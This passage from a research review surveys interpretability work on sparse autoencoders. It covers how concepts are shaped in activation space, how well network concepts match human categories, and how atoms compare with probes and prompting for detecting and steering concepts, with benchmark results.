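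Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if the dictionary contains the right atoms, no two atoms are too similar and the reconstruction is accurate. For a circle, any two atoms must have a cosine similarity below 1/3. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an ideal one, so it shows that capture is possible but not that training will produce it.

They tested this on synthetic activations in 128 dimensions, built from 48 known shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation combined four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and measured how well each shape could be rebuilt from as many atoms as it had embedding dimensions. The SAEs captured shapes best with about four active atoms and moved into dilution with more.

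This optimum is surprisingly low. Four of these shapes together have 10 or 11 embedding dimensions on average, so four active atoms cannot capture them all at once. The groups of atoms that matched the true shapes most clearly appeared at 8 to 16 active atoms. The experiment supports the claim that the number of active atoms matters, but it does not identify the best number.

The researchers then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using five kinds of SAE and concepts such as temperature, colour, age and years. None of the SAEs captured the concepts compactly. Reconstruction kept improving even after the number of atoms was well above each concept's embedding dimension, which is the sign of dilution. For years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit of the year and others that carried information about the decade.

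A user who examines one of these atoms sees only part of the concept, and steering with it may push the activation off the surface. Dilution could also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, since many sets of atoms can cover the same surface.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

Recovering a whole surface from its fragments requires knowing which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, but this can fail because the two atoms that capture a circle may be at right angles, as may atoms on distant patches of the same surface.

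Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by when they are active, using the Ising model from physics. For each atom *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each combination a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often an atom is active in general, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly two atoms are linked once all the others are taken into account. Under capture, the atoms are active together and *J* is positive. Under shattering, "Monday" and "Tuesday" exclude each other and *J* is negative. Dilution gives a mixture. Strong links of either sign suggest that two atoms belong to the same surface.

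The researchers took the three best atoms for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared how well five measures of similarity separated the concepts. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated them most clearly. Similarity of direction did not separate them. However, the test used only nine atoms, and Engels and colleagues did find circles by grouping directions, so the result does not show that directions are useless for this purpose.

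When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that no one had looked for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a measurement was in scientific text. The researchers did not include this group in their steering experiments, so it is unclear whether Llama uses it. They describe grouping atoms afterwards as a workaround until better methods exist. Rare atoms are especially hard to group because two unrelated atoms that are each active on one token in 1,000 would overlap on only one in a million, so telling exclusion from chance takes a lot of text.

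### Concepts as bounded regions around typical examples

In their study of the vision model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which holds that concepts are regions with definite limits. Under this hypothesis, concepts are built from groups of archetypes, which are extreme or typical cases such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. An activation is the sum of one weighted average of archetypes from each group, where the weights in each average are never negative and add up to 1.

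Suppose "rabbit" is (2, 0, 0), "fox" is (0, 2, 0), "brown" is (0, 0, 1) and "white" is (0, 0, −1). A brown animal that looks three quarters rabbit and one quarter fox is (1.5, 0.5, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1.5, 0.5, 1). The possible weighted averages of a group's archetypes form a convex shape, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives a Minkowski sum, hence the name.

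This hypothesis and the linear one have different implications for steering. If "rabbit" is a direction, adding more of it should keep making the activation more rabbit-like. If "rabbit" is an archetype, the activation is most rabbit-like at the archetype, and steering further leads to activations with no clear meaning.

Part of the argument comes from how the model works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the image's tokens, and the model adds the outputs of its heads. The result is a sum of averages, but the vectors being averaged change with every image, so they need not be archetypes people would recognise. The other evidence is indirect. The dictionary's directions clustered, and the tokens of one image formed a connected set with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed information about position. Curved surfaces could also produce both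 patterns.

Bhalla and colleagues show why the separate groups matter. A dictionary that described each activation as an average of typical activations would need entries such as "brown rabbit" and "white fox". They prove that no such entry can closely match the part of the activation that represents the animal alone, unless the part for colour is close to zero. To find the archetypes of "rabbit" and "brown" separately, a method would need a different set of weights for each group.

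### The case for single directions

Much of this evidence is compatible with a weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues agree that activations are sums of separate parts, and that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace. They reject only the claim that every part is one-dimensional. Two directions can describe a circle without losing information, although neither direction means much by itself.

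Directions are also easier to test, because a researcher can add more or less of one and watch the output change. There is no obvious way to add a concept represented as a region, and with a curved surface the researcher has to decide what lies between the known points. On the scale of claims that Shi and colleagues use, a successful probe ranks low whatever the shape of its boundary.

Richer shapes also fit more easily by chance. A linear classifier can nearly always separate 400 examples in a space of 2,048 dimensions, even if their labels are random. A classifier with the kernel described earlier can separate any distinct examples with any labels, even in a layer with two neurons. High accuracy on the examples used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the layer represents the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their regions on new examples and against shuffled labels, and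 some of the regions for birds in earlier layers failed the shuffled-label test.

Curves need similar checks, because a smooth loop can be drawn through any seven points. The shortest loop through the points for the days of the week follows calendar order. This is unlikely to be chance, since seven points have 360 possible orders around a loop, counting both directions as the same. The order is therefore real, but the fitting procedure supplies the curve between the points, and Gupta and colleagues found little support for that curve.

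A reasonable approach is to start with a direction and use a more complex shape only if it better predicts new examples or the effects of interventions. Many concepts may never need a more complex shape. Bhalla and colleagues argue for moving beyond directions, but they list five of the nine concepts they studied in Llama as lines or one-dimensional scales, including temperature, age and the formality of a text.

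## How closely network concepts follow human categories

Readers have to relate a network's concept to categories they already use, whatever shape the concept has in activation space. Psychologists have studied the structure of these categories since the 1970s.

People sort things at several levels of generality but prefer one in the middle. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues argued in 1976 that this level is basic. Someone who sees a picture of a kitchen chair will usually call it a "chair", not "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". Chairs have a lot in common and differ clearly from tables, whereas pieces of furniture have much less in common and kitchen chairs differ little from other chairs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is not built to favor this level.

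Membership in a human category is also a matter of degree. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) collected ratings from three classic studies, in which people rated an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a poor example, and a dress as more typical clothing than a plaster. Prototype theory explains this by proposing that people organise a category around its most typical members instead of a list of properties all members share. Exemplar theory proposes that people compare new things with instances they remember.

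For many everyday categories, nobody can state conditions that all members and only members meet. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) therefore treats interpretability as something to measure by asking people. Some disagreement between an atom and a label is harmless. For example, if a "fruit" atom is active on oranges but not on squashes, it misses only a case that people also find doubtful.

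### Word categories in language models

Shani and colleagues used the ratings, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 language models. They grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors at the models' input and about 0.55 for those from each model's best layer.

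Larger models did not match human categories more closely. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding the scores of models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, came close to the best scores of recent models.

The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the correlation between their scores and people's ratings was below 0.2. These correlations come from the input vectors, so later layers may represent typicality better.

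Shani and colleagues also argue that models group words more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping by

cost = bits + β × spread,

where "bits" is how much information an item's group gives about which item it is, "spread" is the average squared distance from an item to its group's centre, and β sets their relative importance. Telling eight items apart takes 3 bits, for example, and dividing them into two groups of four supplies 1 of these. The models' clusters had lower costs than the human categories, which the researchers take as a sign that human concepts serve flexibility rather than compression. But the comparison favours the models, because the clustering algorithm looks for groups with little spread in the model's own space. People did not form their categories to be compact in that space.

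### One vector per image

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) studies how a network arranges the members of a single category, which agreement across many categories doesn't show. It fits a separate concept vector to each photograph. In a photograph where someone has outlined a car, the method learns one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the layer's activation maps reproduces the outline. Net2Vec learns one set of weights for the whole dataset, which averages out any differences between cars. With one vector per photograph, the vectors for "car" can form several clusters or mix with those for "truck".

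Of the six image networks tested, the two that locate objects in a scene divided "car" into near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the near and middle-distance groups, perhaps because their training photographs mostly showed objects close up. "Person" divided partly by activity, with separate clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing.

In all six networks, vectors overlapped between cars and trucks, cars and buses, buses and trains, and cats and dogs. More than 20 percent of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different category. The researchers also clustered the vectors from all the categories together and measured purity, the extent to which each cluster's members share one category. An average purity of 1 would mean that no cluster was mixed. On COCO, a varied collection of everyday scenes, average purity ranged from 0.22 to 0.61 depending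 on the network and layer.

Some of this overlap came from the human labels. Annotators sometimes outlined the same object under two categories, and the label "truck" included vans, pickups and articulated lorries. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest splitting that label into narrower ones.

The clusters within a category are harder to interpret because each vector separates an object from the background of its own photograph, so the background affects the vector. Surfers, for example, could form a cluster because of the sea behind them. Dividing a category into clusters also did little to help find objects. The average vectors of individual clusters did about as well as, or only slightly better than, one vector fitted to the whole category.

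### Rebuilding labelled concepts from discovered atoms

A few atoms together might match a human category even if no single atom does. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) tested this by comparing SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which learn a direction for each labelled concept. A dictionary's concept cone contains every vector that one can build by adding its atoms in nonnegative amounts, so the atoms can exactly rebuild any labelled concept's direction that lies in the cone.

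Suppose a dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1). The concept (2, 1) is in the cone because it is the sum of the two atoms. The concept (0, 1) is outside the cone, and the closest vector in the cone is (0.5, 0.5). That vector's squared length is 0.5 and the concept's is 1, so the coverage is 0.5. For a list of concepts, coverage is the total squared length of their closest vectors in the cone divided by the total squared length of the concepts. In practice, the calculation also includes a penalty that favours using few atoms.

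Three other measures compare the two models' concepts more closely:

- Alignment finds the labelled concept most correlated with each atom, first by direction and then by activation, and averages the results over all atoms.
- Predictability (*R*²) measures how well a linear regression can predict the labelled concepts' activations from the atoms' activations.
- Agreement (F1) measures whether the strongest atoms on an image correspond to the strongest labelled concepts there.

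The researchers checked the measures by comparing a trained SAE with one that had random weights. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Predictability | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Alignment | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The random dictionary had much higher coverage because its atoms point in all directions. In a plane, for example, three atoms spaced evenly around a circle can rebuild any vector, so their coverage is 1 for any list of concepts. High coverage therefore means little unless the other scores are also high.

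The trained dictionary's advantage was smaller on bird photographs, where predictability was 0.96 for the trained dictionary and 0.85 for the random one. With a vision transformer in place of ResNet-50, the two dictionaries' alignment on birds was almost identical. Labelled concepts can thus be easy to predict even from the atoms of a random dictionary.

Allowing more active atoms improved coverage, predictability and agreement but reduced alignment by direction. Rocchi and colleagues found the best balance at an intermediate level of sparsity. They report it as about 0.01 to 0.05 percent of atoms active, but they probably mean 1 to 5 percent, written as a fraction, because 0.01 percent of a 4,000-atom dictionary is less than one atom. The best dictionary size was about twice the number of neurons. Larger dictionaries added little coverage and had lower alignment.

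Part of that fall may come from how alignment is calculated. The score is averaged over atoms rather than labelled concepts, so an atom that represents a real but unlabelled concept lowers it. The recommended size therefore suits people who want to recover a particular list of concepts, but may not suit those looking for new ones. The researchers describe the labels as only a partial reference, limited by the choices of the people who wrote them.

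### Mistakes that cross human groupings

A network's mistakes are another sign of how it groups things. Mistaking an oak for a maple fits human categories better than mistaking it for an elephant. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) measures this fit by adding up the network's output probabilities within each human category.

Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three kinds of tree. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 1.37 bits at the level of species and zero at the level of "tree", because the three probabilities sum to 1. If the network gave the same probabilities to a tree, a fruit and an elephant, moving up a level would not reduce the uncertainty.

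One study examined a small classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs whose 100 classes are arranged into 20 groups of five. The network was confident of a single class or group in nearly half of all its decisions, but in only 18 percent of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it divided the probability among at least four unrelated concepts. It had learned some groups much better than others. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, combining the five classes into the group "people" removed 74 percent of the uncertainty.

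Some of the mismatches were due to the human groupings. CIFAR-100 has two groups for vehicles only because every group must contain exactly five classes. It also separates sharks from whales and dolphins, which makes sense biologically, but the difference is hard to see in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. When medical coding experts used the method on hospital records, it revealed known problems in the standard hierarchy of diseases, some of which the World Health Organization has since corrected.

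This method uses the network's outputs as a stand-in for its internal concepts. A network might represent "tree" clearly in a middle layer and still spread its final probabilities over unrelated classes when an image is blurred. The 18 percent also comes from one small network with only 67.7 percent accuracy, so it may not apply to stronger networks.

### Patterns in examples of meaningless directions

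When researchers name a neuron or an atom from its most activating examples, they assume that the unit represents what those examples have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. They ran sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and took the ten that most activated a neuron in its final layer. They did the same for random directions, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing how the researchers had chosen it.

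| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons. The patterns in the sentences that most activated a neuron also changed with the collection of text. For one neuron, the sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages they began with dates, and in novels they were about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

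The 14 percent for random sentences suggests that annotator error played some part, but the annotators found far fewer patterns there than in the other sentences, so error doesn't explain them all. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and alike. The four collections also occupy different parts of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one may have nothing to do with those in another. A pattern found in one collection therefore may not describe the direction everywhere.

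This seems to conflict with *Network Dissection*, where rotating AlexNet's activations removed most of the matches with human concepts. But Bau and colleagues compared units with a fixed list of labels, while the annotators who studied BERT could accept any property the sentences shared, even that they were all long, which makes a match much easier to find.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, though some patterns did hold in more than one. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a given neuron's activation in 23 to 30 percent of the cases tested. In about 7 percent, this happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

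### Which units people find coherent

A stricter test is whether people can apply a pattern to new examples. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used this test to compare neurons with dictionary atoms in a study of 481 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or atom and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set, so guessing would be right half the time.

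The researchers used CRAFT to find the atoms. For each of 80 neurons in a network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten atoms from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the atom that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose the correct image without knowing what the unit responded to. For example, if the contrasting images all showed monkeys and only one of the two new images did, they could choose the other. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related ImageNet categories as the activating ones.

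| Experiment | Atoms | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original contrasts | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, matched contrasts | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, matched contrasts | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Atoms did better than neurons in all three experiments, and people recognised atoms from deeper layers more easily. The advantage for ResNet-50 grew when the shortcut became harder to use, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain it. But neurons still did far better than chance. The experiments tested atoms chosen to refine particular neurons, so a typical atom from a dictionary for a whole layer may be more or less coherent than these.

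In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how much the shortcut can matter. They repeated the original task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 as slightly more interpretable, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher once these baselines are subtracted.

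The 2026 study therefore used two tasks that didn't require participants to choose between images. After seeing a feature's top images with heat maps, participants either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The features were SAE atoms from six vision transformers. Two were trained on category labels, and four were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on large collections of images or captioned images. The analysis covered 377 people. A click on a spot with average activity scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100.

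| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located those features least accurately and agreed least on what they were. Confidence was also a poor measure of understanding for PCA's concepts in the ICE study.

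People understood features better when the features were active in small, well-defined parts of an image. They also understood features better in networks that matched human judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Matching human judgments of fine similarity, such as between two butterfly species, made no clear difference. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six networks, and the one for broad similarity was significant on only one of two datasets.

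The supervised networks may have had an advantage because they learned from human category labels. But CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, which also contain human categories, and their features were still harder to understand. Colin and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. A feature can also score badly because heat maps show it poorly, as with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" atoms.

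### Two views of a mismatch

On one view, an explanation fails when its concepts don't match human categories, because it is meant to help a reader, and a unit the reader can't relate to anything familiar doesn't help. There is also good evidence that many mismatches come from the methods used to find concepts. Dictionary training can split or merge concepts simply because doing so lowers its loss, and results from random directions in BERT show that a convincing pattern in a unit's top examples can reveal little about the unit.

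On the other view, a mismatch can reveal a concept that people lack. The best support comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concept vectors from the network and looked for ones that were new to human chess and could be taught. They showed four grandmasters example positions for these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at finding its moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. The result suggests that experts can learn from a concept that nobody had named, though the sample was small and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions.

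A departure from human thinking is more likely to be an improvement in chess, because AlphaZero plays better than any person and the quality of a move can be checked independently. We don't have the same reason to trust the CIFAR-100 classifier's groupings, since it was wrong on about a third of its images. Its grouping of sharks with whales may still help us understand what can be seen in small photographs.

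One way to tell the two views apart for a particular atom is to teach it to people. If they can study its examples and then predict where it will be active in new data, they have learned a real regularity, even if they have no word for it. Changing the atom's value would show whether the network uses that regularity too. A failure to learn is less conclusive. Participants in the 2026 study saw only nine images per feature and spent only 10 to 13 minutes on the whole experiment, so they might have understood some of the features they missed if they had had more examples or expertise.

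## Named directions and discovered concepts compared in use

How closely an atom has to match a human concept depends on what the atom is used for. People use concepts in a network's activations to detect things they can already name, to change the network's behaviour by altering those concepts, and to find things nobody thought to look for. A company that wants to flag harmful requests to its chatbot already has a concept in mind, so it can collect examples and fit a direction to them, as one fits a CAV. A dictionary of atoms is only worth training for this task if it detects harmful requests better than that direction does. Someone who wants to know why readers click on some headlines has no concept to collect examples of, so they can't fit a direction in this way.

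### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting named concepts and for steering with them. They used two layers each of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a public list of labels for the atoms in Gemma Scope. Language models wrote 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The test texts included harder counterexamples, which used a related word in a different sense.

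The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

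| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Rank-one fine-tuned intervention | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE atom, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE atom, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

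Prompting detects a concept by asking a language model whether a text contains it, and steers by telling Gemma to include it. The rank-one intervention learns a single direction that detects the concept and, when added to the activations, makes the model more likely to produce the example texts.

The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts about equally well, but the difference in means was more than twice as good at steering. This fits the earlier finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is often the wrong one for steering.

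Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from the atoms' labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. When they instead used the training texts to choose an atom for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing atoms this way did not improve steering, so an atom can be active on the right texts without producing the concept when someone adds its direction.

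The detection test was also fairly easy, since simply counting words scored 0.914. It therefore says little about subtle concepts or poor training data.

### Probes under difficult conditions

A probe trained on thousands of neurons can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, especially if there are few examples or some are mislabelled. A probe limited to a few meaningful atoms should be less prone to this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players or deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

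They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they took the 16 or 128 atoms whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They also applied five standard methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network, to the original activations.

If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best test score, an SAE probe can outperform the standard methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated someone choosing from a toolkit: for each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added.

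With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5 percent. Because wrong labels would also make the validation data unreliable, the researchers tested that condition by comparing one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

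SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. In one task, a single atom detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The atom was completely inactive on the French phrase, though nothing in its label, "mentions of living rooms", indicated this gap. Absorption can cause similar gaps within a single language.

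An earlier report had found that SAE probes using each atom's highest activation anywhere in the text came out slightly ahead of standard probes. On 60 of the datasets, these SAE probes beat standard probes that used only the last token 19.6 percent of the time. When the standard probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

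### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving SAE research lower priority. They had tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. Some test requests used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capitals.

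An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A single SAE atom could not fit the training data. About 20 atoms together fit it and also worked on new requests of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request when applied to the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

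The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the linear probe combines many concepts and the SAE may be working as intended. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility but conclude that the SAE would still be the wrong tool for the task.

The DeepMind team says that this result alone would not have changed its plans. It also cites work by Wu and Kantamneni, and a study in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. These results are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind project and the study of 113 tasks. The team argues more broadly that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives. It still expects SAEs to be useful for debugging datasets and investigating puzzling behaviour in models.

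### Choosing atoms with labelled data

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They started with labelled texts and looked for atoms that matched the labels, instead of starting with the atoms and describing them. The texts were posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

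For each post, the researchers calculated the share of tokens on which each atom was active and measured how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and atoms with little estimated effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of atom and tag.

They steered Gemma 2 9B by fixing the chosen atom at a high value. For several of the sites, the atoms roughly matched LoRA's AxBench score of around 0.6 on this model, but prompting was still better.

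The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of testing it on their own tags. Their tags seem to have been easier concepts than AxBench's, since prompting also scored higher on them. But easier concepts do not explain the whole improvement, because the chosen atoms came close to prompting on the grade for containing the concept, while random atoms with their public labels remained well behind.

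Because the selection keeps only the atoms that work, it shows that a dictionary contains some atoms that steer well, but not that it contains one for every concept a user might want. The selection also needs labelled data, which a user could instead use to fit a direction. The researchers could not get good steering from a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B.

In one of their examples, a model steered with an atom for alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. Steered with an atom for China, it answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing, and scored zero. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with atoms "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking an atom's label than for products. If a concept lies on a curved surface, pushing along one atom can also move the activation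 off that surface.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

The negative results so far all concern concepts that the researchers could name beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful when the concept is the answer to the researcher's question. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it as that answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it makes people click on headlines.

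The best evidence comes from a method that Movva and others developed for generating hypotheses. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects atoms that predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model name them. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful. The method also did better than a version without an SAE, which selected entries of the embeddings instead. Movva is an author of both papers, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

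An imperfect atom does less harm when it is used to suggest a concept than when it is used as a detector. Once the atom has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and no longer need the atom. If the atom is inactive on some headlines about protests, researchers will still label those headlines as being about protests.

However, searching through many atoms will turn up some that predict the outcome by chance. If 10,000 atoms had no relation to clicks, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still pick out about 500. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that researchers who generate hypotheses on a large scale also test them statistically on the same scale.

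Researchers have also used atoms to audit language models and their training data. Peng and colleagues describe work that compared two sizes of the model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Another project used atoms to examine human ratings of chatbot answers, which developers use for training. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

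Atoms can also reveal intermediate steps in a model's computation. After a model wrote the first line of a rhyming couplet, an atom for "rabbit" was already active, and the second line ended with that word. Interventions confirmed that the model had selected the rhyme in advance. But Shi and colleagues report that the researchers who ran these experiments found their explanations satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues also report that when dictionaries were trained jointly on two models to find differences between them, some of the atoms that seemed to belong to only one model were partly a product of the training objective.

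It is less clear that atoms are needed to find faults in datasets. In one of Kantamneni's tasks, distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, an atom that responded mainly to punctuation scored 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But their logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

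The result was similar for CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. An atom for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and three language models, by majority vote, marked 25 percent of a sample of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression had exposed the same problem, although the atom was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

The DeepMind team also used atoms to discover that its harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently. For example, requests from one source tended to end in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the linear probe. It thinks it could have found the differences without an SAE, given more time.

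The main advantage of atoms may therefore be convenience. Public dictionaries come with labels, and several atoms can separate cues that a single fitted direction would combine. But a useful atom is easy to miss if its label is wrong. One atom identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, yet its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Dictionaries with random directions

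Dictionaries can also score well when they have learned much less than they seem to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random atom directions, so it could learn only when to use them. The second could adjust the directions, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at or above 0.8. The third had fixed, random encoder directions, so it could learn the atoms' directions but had little control over which inputs activated them.

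These are the results for one kind of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 atoms and 160 active at a time:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection with one atom | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atom directions kept near random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atom directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

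Guessing would score 0.50 on detection. The editing test measures whether a method can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

Descriptions of the atoms predicted when the atoms would be active almost as well for the dictionary with near-random directions (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). But no restricted dictionary matched the trained one on everything. The dictionary with near-random directions did well at editing and interpretability but worse at detection. The one with fixed atom directions came close to the trained dictionary at detection but was much worse at editing.

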